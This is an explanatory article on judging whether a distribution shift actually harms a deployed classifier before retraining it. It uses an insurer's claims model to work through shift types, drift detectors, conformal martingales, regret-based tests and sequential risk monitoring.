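# When to update a deployed model: judging whether a distribution shift does real harm before acting on it

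## What it means to decide on a model update

Updating a deployed model means changing a machine-learning system that is already in use, from a small adjustment to its output probabilities to a full replacement. The need arises because a model learns from past examples, and new cases rarely stay like them for long. Customers change, prices rise, or someone redesigns a form. The model may then make more mistakes than it did in testing, or it may work just as well. Someone has to judge whether it has become less accurate and whether changing it would help enough to justify the work. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, writes that most teams decide by rule of thumb, retraining every night, when a dashboard alarm fires, or when somebody notices a problem.

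Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a week. A classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, marks every claim for immediate payment or for review by an examiner. It is wrong on 10% of them, or about 10,000 claims a week. Staff cannot check every claim, so each week they draw 500 at random and work out the right decisions by hand. A monitoring program then raises an alarm because this month's claims are for higher amounts than those in the training data and more of them concern water damage. The team could retrain the model on recent claims, search for a fault in the data, wait for more hand checks, or ignore the alarm, but the alarm alone gives no reason to choose one of these over the others.

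*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) compares a deployed model with an ideal learner that revises its beliefs after every observation and so never goes out of date. Real organisations have to choose when to update because they train, validate and approve a model as one job, and the deployed version stays frozen until the next one. Some advertising and recommendation systems come close to the ideal by updating on every batch of data, so their operators decide how much the system should learn from each observation instead.

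### Risk and the kinds of shift

To say that the classifier does well or badly, the team needs a measure. It first picks a loss, a number that states how bad a given prediction is when set against the truth. The model's risk is its expected loss on a given population:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, X is the recorded details of a claim (its features), Y is the correct decision (its label), and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, which is 0.10 in the example. An insurer that considers paying a fraudulent claim worse than delaying an honest one can give the first mistake a larger loss, which changes the risk of the same predictions. Risk also depends on the population, so the classifier may have a different risk on this month's claims than on last year's. The team can only estimate these risks, using the claims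 whose correct decision it knows.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data used to train and test it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance that the operator fixes in advance, and benign otherwise. Suppose the insurer sets its tolerance at two percentage points. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 13% is then harmful and means 3,000 more wrong decisions a week. A rise to 11.5% is benign because it is within the tolerance, but it still means 1,500 more wrong decisions a week, which may harm the people who made those claims. The tolerance can also be relative, such as a fifth more risk than before, or the operator can set a fixed ceiling on the error rate, whatever the earlier rate was.

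The standard classification of shifts ignores harm and looks at which part of the distribution has moved. The joint distribution of features and labels factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) adopts three kinds of shift from a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, each defined by which factors change and which stay the same.

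In covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the chance that a case with given features belongs to a given class, stays the same. The insurer receives many more claims for water damage in a wet winter, but the right decision on any particular claim is the same as it would have been in summer.

In label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change, but the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose 20% of claims used to need an examiner's review and 30% do now. In both periods, a receipt is missing from 40% of the claims that need review and 10% of those that don't. Out of every 100 claims, 8 used to lack a receipt and need review, and another 8 lacked a receipt but didn't need review, so a claim with a missing receipt had a 50% chance of needing review. Those numbers are now 12 and 7, which raises the chance to 63%, but the model still outputs 50%.

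Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. For example, if the insurer stops covering slow leaks, a claim that it should have paid in March should go to an examiner in April, even though every recorded detail is identical. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves the term for cases in which P(X) stays the same, whereas Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use "real concept drift" for any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Read literally, the broader definition would also include the missing receipts. Engineers often call any shift "drift".

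Real distribution shifts tend to be mixtures of types. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a medical example. During an epidemic, the share of patients with a disease changes, which looks like label shift, but mutations and partly effective vaccines may also change the symptoms, which doesn't fit the definition of label shift. They conclude that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful rather than on its type. That seems right for alarms, but the type becomes useful again when the team has to choose a remedy.

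### Four questions in one decision

The insurer's team has to find out whether the data have changed, whether performance has fallen, whether an update would restore it, and whether the gain would outweigh the drawbacks. Each question needs its own evidence, though people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to all four.

The monitoring program has dealt with the first. It needed no labels because it only compared the features of recent claims with those of old ones. With 100,000 claims a week, this comparison can detect very small differences.

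To tell whether performance has fallen, the team has to measure risk, which requires correct decisions to compare with the model's. Here it has 500 a week. Inputs can shift without hurting performance, and performance can also fall when the inputs stay the same. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) treats a detected change in the inputs as a sign that "something has changed", not as a reliable forecast of harm. The new rule about slow leaks would raise the error rate without changing the incoming claims, so a program that monitors only the features would miss the problem.

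The third question is how well a retrained model would perform, both at first and over time. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) distinguish this forecast, which a retraining decision requires, from the more familiar task of estimating how an existing model performs on new data. Say the error rate has risen to 13%. If this winter's claims are harder to judge, with worse photographs and vaguer descriptions, a model trained on them might still be wrong on 12%. The update would then prevent 1,000 wrong decisions a week, and the budget should be based on that figure rather than on the 3,000 by which weekly errors have risen.

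An update can help even if performance has not fallen. Labelled claims accumulate over a year, and a model trained on the larger collection might lower the error rate from 10% to 9% without any shift. So a "no" to one of the questions does not rule out an update. If performance has not fallen, the update is not urgent, but it may still improve the model.

Finally, Katz thinks the decision to retrain should depend on the question "Is acting worth it?" rather than "Is this surprising?", the question behind a classical control chart. To answer it, the team must measure the resources an update takes and the harm from wrong decisions in the same units, which few organisations have done. Regol and colleagues give this as one of three reasons the decision is hard. The others are that the decision-maker usually has only a few past models and datasets to go by, and that nobody knows in advance how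 far a shift will go or how much damage it will do.

### What the team can do

The insurer has seven options: do nothing, collect more labels, repair the data pipeline, recalibrate, retrain, roll back, or withdraw the model. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) object to the usual framing of retrain or don't, because people who run such systems also routinely escalate to a human and reverse bad releases. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize monitoring that ends with an alarm and doesn't specify a response. The seven options combine the lists in these two papers with those of other writers.

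The first three responses leave the model as it is. Doing nothing is right when the shift is benign and no better model is within reach. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish doing nothing from an alert, in which the old model keeps running but a person investigates and monitoring becomes stricter. Collecting labels provides more information. For two weeks, staff might check 2,000 claims a week instead of the usual 500. Repairing the pipeline is right when the claims are the same but are being recorded differently. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe how a failed join between two database tables can fill a column with zeros. At the insurer, this might make every customer suddenly appear to have no earlier claims. A model retrained on those zeros would learn to ignore claim history, which would be available again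 as soon as an engineer fixed the join.

Recalibration, retraining and rollback all count as updates, because each changes the deployed model. Recalibration adjusts only the model's predicted probabilities, so that they match observed frequencies. In the label-shift example, it would move the predicted probability for a missing receipt from 50% towards 63%. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses isotonic regression for this, which changes the probabilities but keeps the cases in the same order. Recalibration takes little effort, but it can't help a model that now ranks the wrong claims as the most suspicious. Retraining can, because it fits the model to recent data, provided that enough recent claims have labels. At 500 checks a week, a month yields about 2,000 labels. Rollback restores an earlier version, which works when the last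 update caused the harm. If the harm comes from a change in the data, the earlier version will usually be more out of date than the current one.

Withdrawal moves decisions from the model to people or a simpler rule. Lamaakal and colleagues use it as immediate protection during a slower repair. Withdrawal can also be partial. *dashi* (2026), a software library for describing shifts, comes with advice to restrict deployment where a data source differs too much from the one the model was trained on. The insurer could send all slow-leak claims to examiners and leave the rest to the classifier, but it could hardly send all 100,000 claims, because its staff can currently check only 500.

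In their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators expect banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping models that don't perform as expected. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves the choice among the three to each bank.

### Schedules and triggers

A team can update too often, paying for training and testing and risking a bad release each time for little gain. It can update too late, so that extra wrong decisions add up every week. It can also act on noise. If 500 hand checks find about 50 errors on average, the team may see 60 in one week and try to repair a model that has not changed.

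How exposed a team is to each mistake depends partly on what triggers an update. On a fixed schedule, the insurer retrains on the first of every month whatever the claims look like. Gama and colleagues call this blind adaptation because it involves no attempt to detect a change. Dasari notes that it is predictable, needs no tuning and cannot be set off by chance fluctuations. Its weakness is that updates come at the same pace however much the data are changing. A shift that begins on the second of the month can do damage for four weeks before the next update, and in a quiet year most of the twelve updates may achieve nothing.

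A trigger is a rule that turns monitoring results into a decision to update or to investigate. Gama and colleagues call adaptation that relies on a trigger "informed". One simple trigger in Dasari's comparison averages the model's recent errors and fires when the average passes a threshold. Another, ADWIN, looks for a point in the recent record where the error rates before and after differ by more than chance would readily explain. Any trigger can fire when no harmful shift has occurred (a false alarm), and any trigger takes some time to fire after a harmful shift begins (the detection delay). Reducing false alarms tends to lengthen the delay, and vice versa. If the insurer acts whenever a week's checks show more than 11% errors, it will often react to chance variation, but if it waits for 15%, it will probably fail to act on a rise to 13%.

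Triggers also differ in which of the four questions they address. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, names five occasions for retraining: a manual request, a schedule, the arrival of new training data, a noticeable drop in performance, and a significant change in the distribution of the features. The guide calls the last of these concept drift, although a change in the features alone would be covariate shift under the definitions above. It recommends retraining in that case because the full performance of a live model is hard to assess. Podkopaev and Ramdas would raise the alarm only on evidence that risk has risen past the tolerance. Their rule needs labels, and where labels arrive late or never, a change in the features may be the only warning available. In that case, the change is a good reason to investigate but a much weaker reason to retrain. Regol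 and colleagues add that neither a detected shift nor a detected loss accounts for how much money or time an update takes, so a rule based on either will recommend the same update to a firm that can retrain overnight for a few dollars and to one that needs three months of approvals.

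## Why a detected shift may do no harm

The insurer's alarm came from a shift detector, also called a drift detector, which compared recent claims with old ones. Detectors define a change in various ways, and the definition rarely includes harm. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) divides them into two groups. Error-based detectors track the model's mistakes, so they need the true label soon after each prediction. Distribution-based detectors compare the data, usually the features, and need no labels.

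### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two batches of data would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of cases whose value is at most x. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 50% of the old claims and 49% of the new ones were for $2,000 or less, D is at least 0.01. An alarm means that two samples from the same distribution would rarely have a gap as large as D.

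A model with 40 features needs 40 such tests, each stricter than a single test would be, or they will keep raising false alarms by chance. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that testing feature by feature also misses a change that affects only the correlations between features. A kernel two-sample test can detect such a change because it compares all features together. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), grows when cases resemble others from their own batch more than cases from the other batch.

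The gap that counts as significant shrinks as the samples grow. For two samples of n cases each, the usual 5% threshold for D is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.086 for two samples of 500 claims and 0.006 for two full weeks of 100,000 claims each. The one-point change in small claims would go undetected among the hand-checked claims but would be significant between two full weeks, where chance would produce it only about once in 11,000 comparisons. The change would still hardly matter if, for example, the classifier were wrong on 8% of claims up to $2,000 and on 12% of larger ones. Moving one claim in a hundred from the lower band to the upper would then raise the error rate from 10% to 10.04%, or 40 more wrong decisions a week.

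The same thing happened with real sales-forecasting models. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck et al., 2022) used KS tests to look for shifts in features or predictions that might warn of a coming change in performance. Every test was highly significant and none was operationally meaningful, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). One remedy is to set a threshold on the size of the gap. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) uses tests that measure the distance between two distributions as well as the probability that they differ. An operator can then ignore any distance D below a threshold such as 0.05, which removes alarms about trivial shifts but not about large, harmless ones.

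### Windows and bets

Claims arrive continuously, so a detector also needs a rule for which cases to compare. Kolmogorov-Smirnov windowing (KSWIN) keeps a window of recent cases and uses the KS test to compare the newest r with r drawn at random from the rest. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) notes that using KSWIN on features assumes that any change in P(X) will also change P(Y | X). Covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, violates that assumption. KSWIN can also miss a recurring change if its samples keep coming from the same stage of the cycle, as *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020) acknowledges.

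Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. It keeps a window of recent values, typically the model's errors, and tries cutting it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older part. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the threshold as

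ε = √( ln(4|W| / δ) / 2m )

where |W| is the number of cases in the window and δ limits alarms due to chance. For parts with n₀ and n₁ cases, m is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). With 2,000 older hand checks, 500 newer ones and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.12, so a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13% would not set off the alarm.

When ADWIN monitors a model's errors, its alarm comes much closer to indicating harm than an alarm about features does. But ADWIN has no minimum size for the changes it reports, so with enough labels a negligible rise in error would trigger it. scikit-multiflow's implementation, `skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN`, tests the absolute difference between the average errors in older and newer data, so it also fires when the model improves.

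In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed a different kind of detector, the conformal test martingale, as a signal to retrain. It tests whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, as it would be if nothing changed over time.

1. Give each new case a score for how well it conforms to what the model expects, for example the true value minus the predicted one.
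2. Find the case's rank among all scores so far and express it as a p-value between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, every p-value in that range is equally likely.
3. Bet against that. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, when betting on small p-values, multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case. A p-value of 0.1 raises the capital by 40% and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. Their method also bets on large p-values and moves money between the two bets.

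While the data are exchangeable, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm that goes off when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off without a shift, however often the operator checks. The 1% doesn't cover alarms about harmless shifts, which are also false alarms for someone deciding whether to update.

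How often a detector raises an alarm over a harmless shift depends on the score it uses. Vovk and colleagues point out that a score based on prediction errors will not react to a moderate covariate shift if the model withstands it, and that no retraining is necessary then. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that even a score based on the true label can fail to distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. They simulated two slow label shifts. When a class grew from 10% to 45% of cases, the error rate did not rise substantially, but when it grew from 50% to 85%, the model became much less accurate. The martingales used to detect the shifts behaved much alike in both cases, and consistently detected only sharp shifts.

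### The same shift with and without harm

Another of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations is simple enough to work out exactly. Each case has two features and belongs to class 0 or class 1. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the class centres are 4 units apart along the first feature. Class 1 makes up 70% of the training data. The best possible classifier is wrong on 2.1% of cases.

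Adding 3 to the second feature of every case creates a benign covariate shift. The KS distance for that feature is 0.87, close to its maximum of 1, but the error rate is still 2.1% because the class depends only on the first feature. At the insurer, inflation might similarly raise every claim amount in a line of business where the amount doesn't affect the right decision. A covariate shift does harm when it moves cases to where the model predicts poorly. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults is benign because they are common in the training data and easier to predict, but patients much older than any in training may get poor predictions.

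In the label shift example, class 1 falls from 70% to 30% of cases without retraining the classifier. The table shows the result, along with two variants in which the class centres are only 2 units apart, so the classes overlap. The first variant has the same shift, while in the second, shown in the last row, class 1 grows instead.

| Distance between centres | Share of class 1 | Error before | Error after | KS distance, first feature |
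|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% → 30% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 70% → 30% | 13.9% | 22.1% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 70% → 90% | 13.9% | 9.8% | 0.14 |

Changing the proportions of the classes adds less than one percentage point to the error rate when the classes are well separated, because few cases lie near the boundary, but more than eight when they overlap. The KS distance is larger for the separated classes, because the change in proportions is easier to see. A threshold on distance would rank the less harmful shift above the more harmful one. Any of the detectors above could pick up the third shift with enough data, but that shift makes the model more accurate.

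Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on whether the tolerance is absolute or relative. The rise in the error rate from 2.1% to 3.0% is within the insurer's limit of two percentage points, but it would exceed a relative limit of 20%, because errors have risen by about 43%.

### Eight business tasks during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared detectors with actual losses on eight tasks from a benchmark of supply-chain records. The models predicted details of orders, such as the payment terms or the sales office. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on data from after July 2020. Each model gave a set of possible answers, sized to contain the right one 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains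 the right answer.

All eight tasks went through the same disruption, but their coverage fell by very different amounts. Coverage for payment terms fell by 77.1 percentage points, from 90.8% to 13.7%. Two other tasks lost more than 70 points, four lost between 8 and 19, and the sales office task lost 0.1.

Three detectors flagged a shift in all eight tasks: MMD, the population stability index (PSI), and a separate classifier trained to tell old records from new ones. The classifier did this almost perfectly. PSI, a measure from credit scoring, compares the share of cases in each range of values. Its result is weak evidence because Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a detection, and the conventional cut-off is 0.1. The detectors' scores had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, though with only eight tasks, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a figure this low.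 Because the detectors flagged every task, their detections did not help identify the three failing models.

The difference seems to come from which features each model relied on. For two of the three worst tasks, the most important feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both the training and the test data. The sales office model also used the sales organisation, where the overlap was 61%. Lee found a correlation of 0.83 between the loss of coverage and the share of a model's feature importance that fell on its top feature. This measure worked for gradient-boosted trees, the type of model in the study, but much less well for random forests and neural networks.

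Lee also tried retraining every quarter, which raised coverage for shipping conditions by 18.9 points, about a quarter of the coverage that task had lost. The gain came from a single training run and was not statistically significant after correcting for testing three tasks (p = 0.11). Payment terms gained 15.5 points, also not significant, and the sales group task went from 0.0% to 2.2%. So an operator who retrained on every alarm would have updated the sales office model, which had lost almost no coverage, and the sales group model, whose coverage stayed too low to be useful.

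### What to count as harm

Lee measured harm as lost coverage, which suits a model that gives sets of answers. The insurer's error rate suits yes-or-no decisions, but it can hide a problem with the probabilities behind them. Suppose the classifier gives 10,000 claims an 80% chance of needing review and another 10,000 a 20% chance. If the probabilities are right, sending the first group to examiners and paying the second leads to 4,000 wrong decisions. If only 70% of the first group and 10% of the second need review, there are still 4,000 wrong decisions, but every probability is ten points too high. That does no harm if the insurer uses only the decisions. If it also uses the probabilities to plan how many examiners to hire, it should monitor calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the Brier score, the average squared difference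 between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Both calibration error and the difficulty of predicting the outcomes raise this score. Here it stays at 0.16 because the share of claims that need review falls from 50% to 40%, which makes outcomes slightly easier to predict and offsets the worse calibration. To see the problem, the insurer would have to compare predicted and observed frequencies directly.

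An average can also hide harm to a small group. If 5% of claims come from one region and the error rate there jumps from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only one point, to 11%. That is within the tolerance, although 1,000 more customers in the region get a wrong decision each week. The insurer can set a separate tolerance for each group, but only about 25 of its 500 weekly checks would come from this region, too few to assess the error rate there quickly. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulates group monitoring without labels, using a separate KS test on the model's outputs at each hospital. These tests can show which site has changed, but not whether patients there are worse off.

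These measures all compare the model with its own past. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, compare a decision with the best alternative available now. Their framework, RADAR, tests its regret:

regret = expected cost of the current decision − lowest expected cost of any available decision

Both costs are measured under present conditions. Risk can rise even when no better decision exists, or stay level while a better one becomes available. In the earlier example of harder winter claims, the error rate rose by three points, but retraining would recover only one. If each error costs one unit and no available model would do better than the retrained one, the regret is one point.

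RADAR is built for planning decisions, such as how to divide a city into police zones, where the planner's priorities may be unknown. It first infers which priorities would have made the existing plan the best choice under the old conditions. It then uses half of the new data to find the best plan for those priorities, and the other half to test whether the existing plan is worse than that plan by at least a set tolerance.

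Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on a simulated shop that divides shelf space among three groups of products. When the products changed but demand for each group did not, RADAR signaled a need for a new plan in 6% of 50 trials at the strongest shift, while a general test for changes in the data raised an alarm in all 50. They also simulated a change in demand that made a different plan better but barely affected the cost of the existing one. RADAR detected this change in 68% of trials, the general test in 66%, and a test based on risk in only 4%.

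Another test of RADAR used Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. A conventional detector signalled a change at every monitoring time. RADAR first did so in June 2016, nearly three years before the city adopted a new plan, which reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%. That improvement makes the alarm plausible, but nobody knows when the old plan became inadequate, and this is a single city examined in hindsight. The method also depends on having the right formula for measuring how well a plan performs. Different priorities may explain the old plan equally well but lead to different conclusions about whether it is still good enough.

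For a classifier, regret is the better measure for deciding whether an update is worth making, but safety alarms are better based on risk, measured overall and for each important group. If the error rate rose to 40% and no available model did better, regret would be zero, but the insurer should still withdraw the model.

### The case for shift detectors

Shift detectors are still useful, mainly because most of them work without labels, which arrive very late in some industries. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Some newer label-free methods try to estimate harm itself, but a plain detector is simpler and can reveal a broken data feed within hours.

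Monitoring only the features can also give earlier warning. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then applied them to red wines, for which the predictions were much worse. A martingale that used only the distance of each wine's features from the training data raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Martingales that used the difference between true and predicted quality took between 55 and 156, depending on the model. The faster alarm was more useful in this case because the shift was harmful.

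Prinster and colleagues address benign shifts with weighted conformal martingales. One martingale uses only the features to detect covariate shift. When it detects a shift, the system estimates how much more or less common each kind of case has become and weights the older cases to match. The main martingale then compares each new case with this reweighted past, so a mild change in the mix of cases no longer registers as unusual. It raises an alarm if the relation between features and labels changes, or if the mix changes so much that reweighting fails. The researchers later added a condition missing from their original proof, but it holds for the covariate shifts they studied.

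They tested the method on US medical spending data with an artificial covariate shift that did not push coverage below its 90% target. The standard martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. When they introduced harmful concept shifts in three datasets, the weighted version needed between 116 and 190 cases on average to detect them, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which tracks risk directly, needed between 537 and 803. Under a looser guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur on average, the gap on the medical spending data was much smaller, at 102 cases against 111. The comparison set the tolerance to zero, so it doesn't show which method is better at ignoring a small rise in risk.

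The weighted martingale still tests for change rather than harm. It bets on both small and large p-values, so a concept shift that made the model more accurate could trigger it too. Its score also depends on the true label, so it lacks the detectors' main advantage of working without labels. The insurer could run it on the 500 claims that staff check each week, but would still need a label-free detector for the other 99,500.

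## Telling a real loss of performance from noise

The 500 weekly hand checks show the classifier's errors directly, but they are only a sample, so the observed error rate varies by chance. The standard error is the typical distance between this rate and the true one. For a true error rate of 10%, it is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points

Suppose the team raises an alarm whenever the observed rate is more than two standard errors above 10%, or above 12.7%. If the observed rate roughly follows a normal distribution, chance alone pushes it that high in 2.3% of weeks, so the probability of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is about 70%. The rule also misses real losses. If the true error rate rises to 12%, the alarm goes off in only about a third of weeks. At 13%, which is beyond the insurer's two-point tolerance, it goes off in 58%.

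Raising the alarm threshold to three standard errors, or 14.0%, cuts the chance of a false alarm during the year to 7%, but a rise to 13% would then trigger the alarm in only a quarter of weeks. Checking more claims would reduce both problems, but staff would have to check 2,000 a week to halve the standard error.

### Many metrics, seasons and wrong labels

Most teams watch more than one number. Suppose the insurer also tracks 20 regions, with 25 checks a week in each. Two standard errors above 10% is now 22%, so six errors set off a region's alarm. If every region's error rate is still 10%, each has six or more errors in 3.3% of weeks, and at least one of the 20 raises a false alarm in about half of all weeks.

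The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of tests, which controls false alarms but makes each test less sensitive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods suit a team that has time to investigate a few false alarms among many real ones.

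A fixed threshold can do even worse when the samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no shift. The population stability index, with the customary threshold of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Alarms become rarer as samples grow because, with ten ranges of values and no shift, the index averages about 9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. The paper's counts of false alarms from other detectors are the same with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction reduced them.

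Seasonal changes in the error rate can look like decay too. If the classifier is wrong on 9% of claims in summer and 11% in winter, a rule that compares every week with the yearly average of 10% will raise an alarm in 11% of winter weeks, about five times as often as it would if the error rate were constant at 10%. The winter rise is real, but it is within the tolerance and will reverse by itself. Comparing each week with the same week last year removes the seasonal pattern but adds noise, because both figures now come from samples. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 points.

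Finally, the people who check the claims make mistakes. If they get 2% of decisions wrong, they will count some of the model's right decisions as errors and miss a few real errors, so a model with a true error rate of 10% will appear to have one of 11.6%. This does little harm while the checkers' error rate stays constant, because it affects old and new measurements alike. But if a new team of checkers gets 5% wrong, the model's apparent error rate rises to 14.0%, although the model is as good as before. Checking more claims won't correct this, because the extra labels are wrong just as often. An experienced examiner could instead review the 70 or so claims a week on which the checkers and the model disagree, and would find the checkers wrong on 22 or 23 of them.

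### Why a pointless update can seem to work

Suppose the true error rate stays at 10% and the two-standard-error alarm goes off by chance. In such weeks the observed rate averages 13.2%. The team retrains the model, the next week's checks show about 10%, and the update seems to have removed more than three percentage points of error. The observed rate would have fallen just as much without the update, because one unlucky sample doesn't make the next one likely to be unlucky too. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After a chance alarm, the observed rate is lower the following week about 99 times in 100, so almost every unnecessary update appears to work.

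For the same reason, real losses look larger than they are. If the error rate has truly risen to 12%, the weeks that set off the alarm average 13.6%. A team that took 13.6% as the true rate would expect an update to recover up to 3.6 points, when the model has lost only two.

To avoid this, the team can estimate the loss from a fresh sample rather than from the week that triggered the alarm. After an update, it can keep the old model running in the background and score both models on the same hand-checked claims. If the old model's error rate has fallen back too, the update did not cause the improvement.

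Requiring a second bad week before acting would remove most false alarms, but a model whose error rate had risen to 13% would pass the second check 42% of the time. Combining the evidence from many weeks would work better.

### A test that allows constant checking

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only when it is computed once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Pooling all the checks so far and recomputing the bound each week breaks that condition. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of zeros and ones with a true average of 0.6, and computed an ordinary lower bound that should lie above the true average at most 10% of the time. The bound met that target at any single sample size. But when they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. The chance of at least one such error approaches 100% as the bound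 is recomputed indefinitely on new data.

Dividing the 10% among the looks restores the guarantee but wastes evidence. If each look gets half the share of the one before, the bound stops tightening even as data accumulate. Reducing the share more gradually lets the bound keep tightening, but in the simulations it remained looser than the one Podkopaev and Ramdas use.

Their bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all times together. The test built on it compares two hypotheses:

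H₀: R_new ≤ R_old + tolerance

H₁: R_new > R_old + tolerance

For the insurer, it would work like this:

1. Choose a loss with a fixed minimum and maximum, a tolerance, and δ, the permitted probability of a false alarm. Here the loss is 0 or 1, the tolerance is two percentage points and δ is 5%, divided equally between the two bounds below.
2. Compute U, an upper confidence bound on the old risk, from labelled claims that the model did not train on. If the model was wrong on 500 of 5,000 such claims, U is about 10.8%. An ordinary bound is enough because this sample doesn't grow.
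3. After each new hand check, or each batch of them, recompute L, the confidence sequence's lower bound on the new risk.
4. Raise the alarm as soon as L > U + tolerance, which here means as soon as L passes 12.8%.

If the risk has risen by no more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if U, the upper bound on the old risk, is below that risk, or L, the lower bound on the new risk, is above that one. Each error has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. The 2.5% for L covers the whole life of the monitor, so the 5% limit holds however often anyone checks.

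One way to build such a bound is with bets like those in the conformal test martingale. For each possible error rate m, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true rate is higher. With a stake of λ, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(1 − m) after a wrong decision and by 1 − λm after a right one. For m = 12.8% and λ = 0.3, these factors are 1.26 and 0.96. If the true rate is 12.8%, the expected factor is 1, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. L is the lowest error rate whose gambler has not yet reached 40. If the true rate is 16%, the gambler betting against 12.8% reaches 40 after roughly 860 checks, or less than two weeks.

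The next table gives the approximate wait for other error rates, assuming that the higher rate applies from the first day of monitoring and that the gambler knows the best stake. Real tests take longer because they have to estimate the stake from the data.

| True error rate | Old rate known to be exactly 10% (alarm line 12.0%) | Old rate estimated from 5,000 claims (alarm line 12.8%) |
|---|---|---|
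| 13% | 16 weeks | 8 years |
| 14% | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 16% | 1 week | 2 weeks |

The test finds large losses quickly but can take years to find one just beyond the tolerance. Much of the wait comes from uncertainty about the old error rate. Teams can easily overlook this uncertainty because they measured the rate only once, before release.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on images that other researchers had artificially corrupted. They trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, set the tolerance at 10 percentage points, and fed it either clean or corrupted digits in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, clean digits caused no apparent loss. Only one corruption, which moved and distorted the digit, was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. Another experiment used photographs and a model that outputs a set of possible labels. Three densities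 of artificial fog all visibly changed the images, but only the densest consistently reduced coverage by more than the five-point tolerance.

These experiments support the central claim that a test of risk can ignore a visible but harmless shift. But the conditions favoured the method, because every label was available and each corruption was present from the first image.

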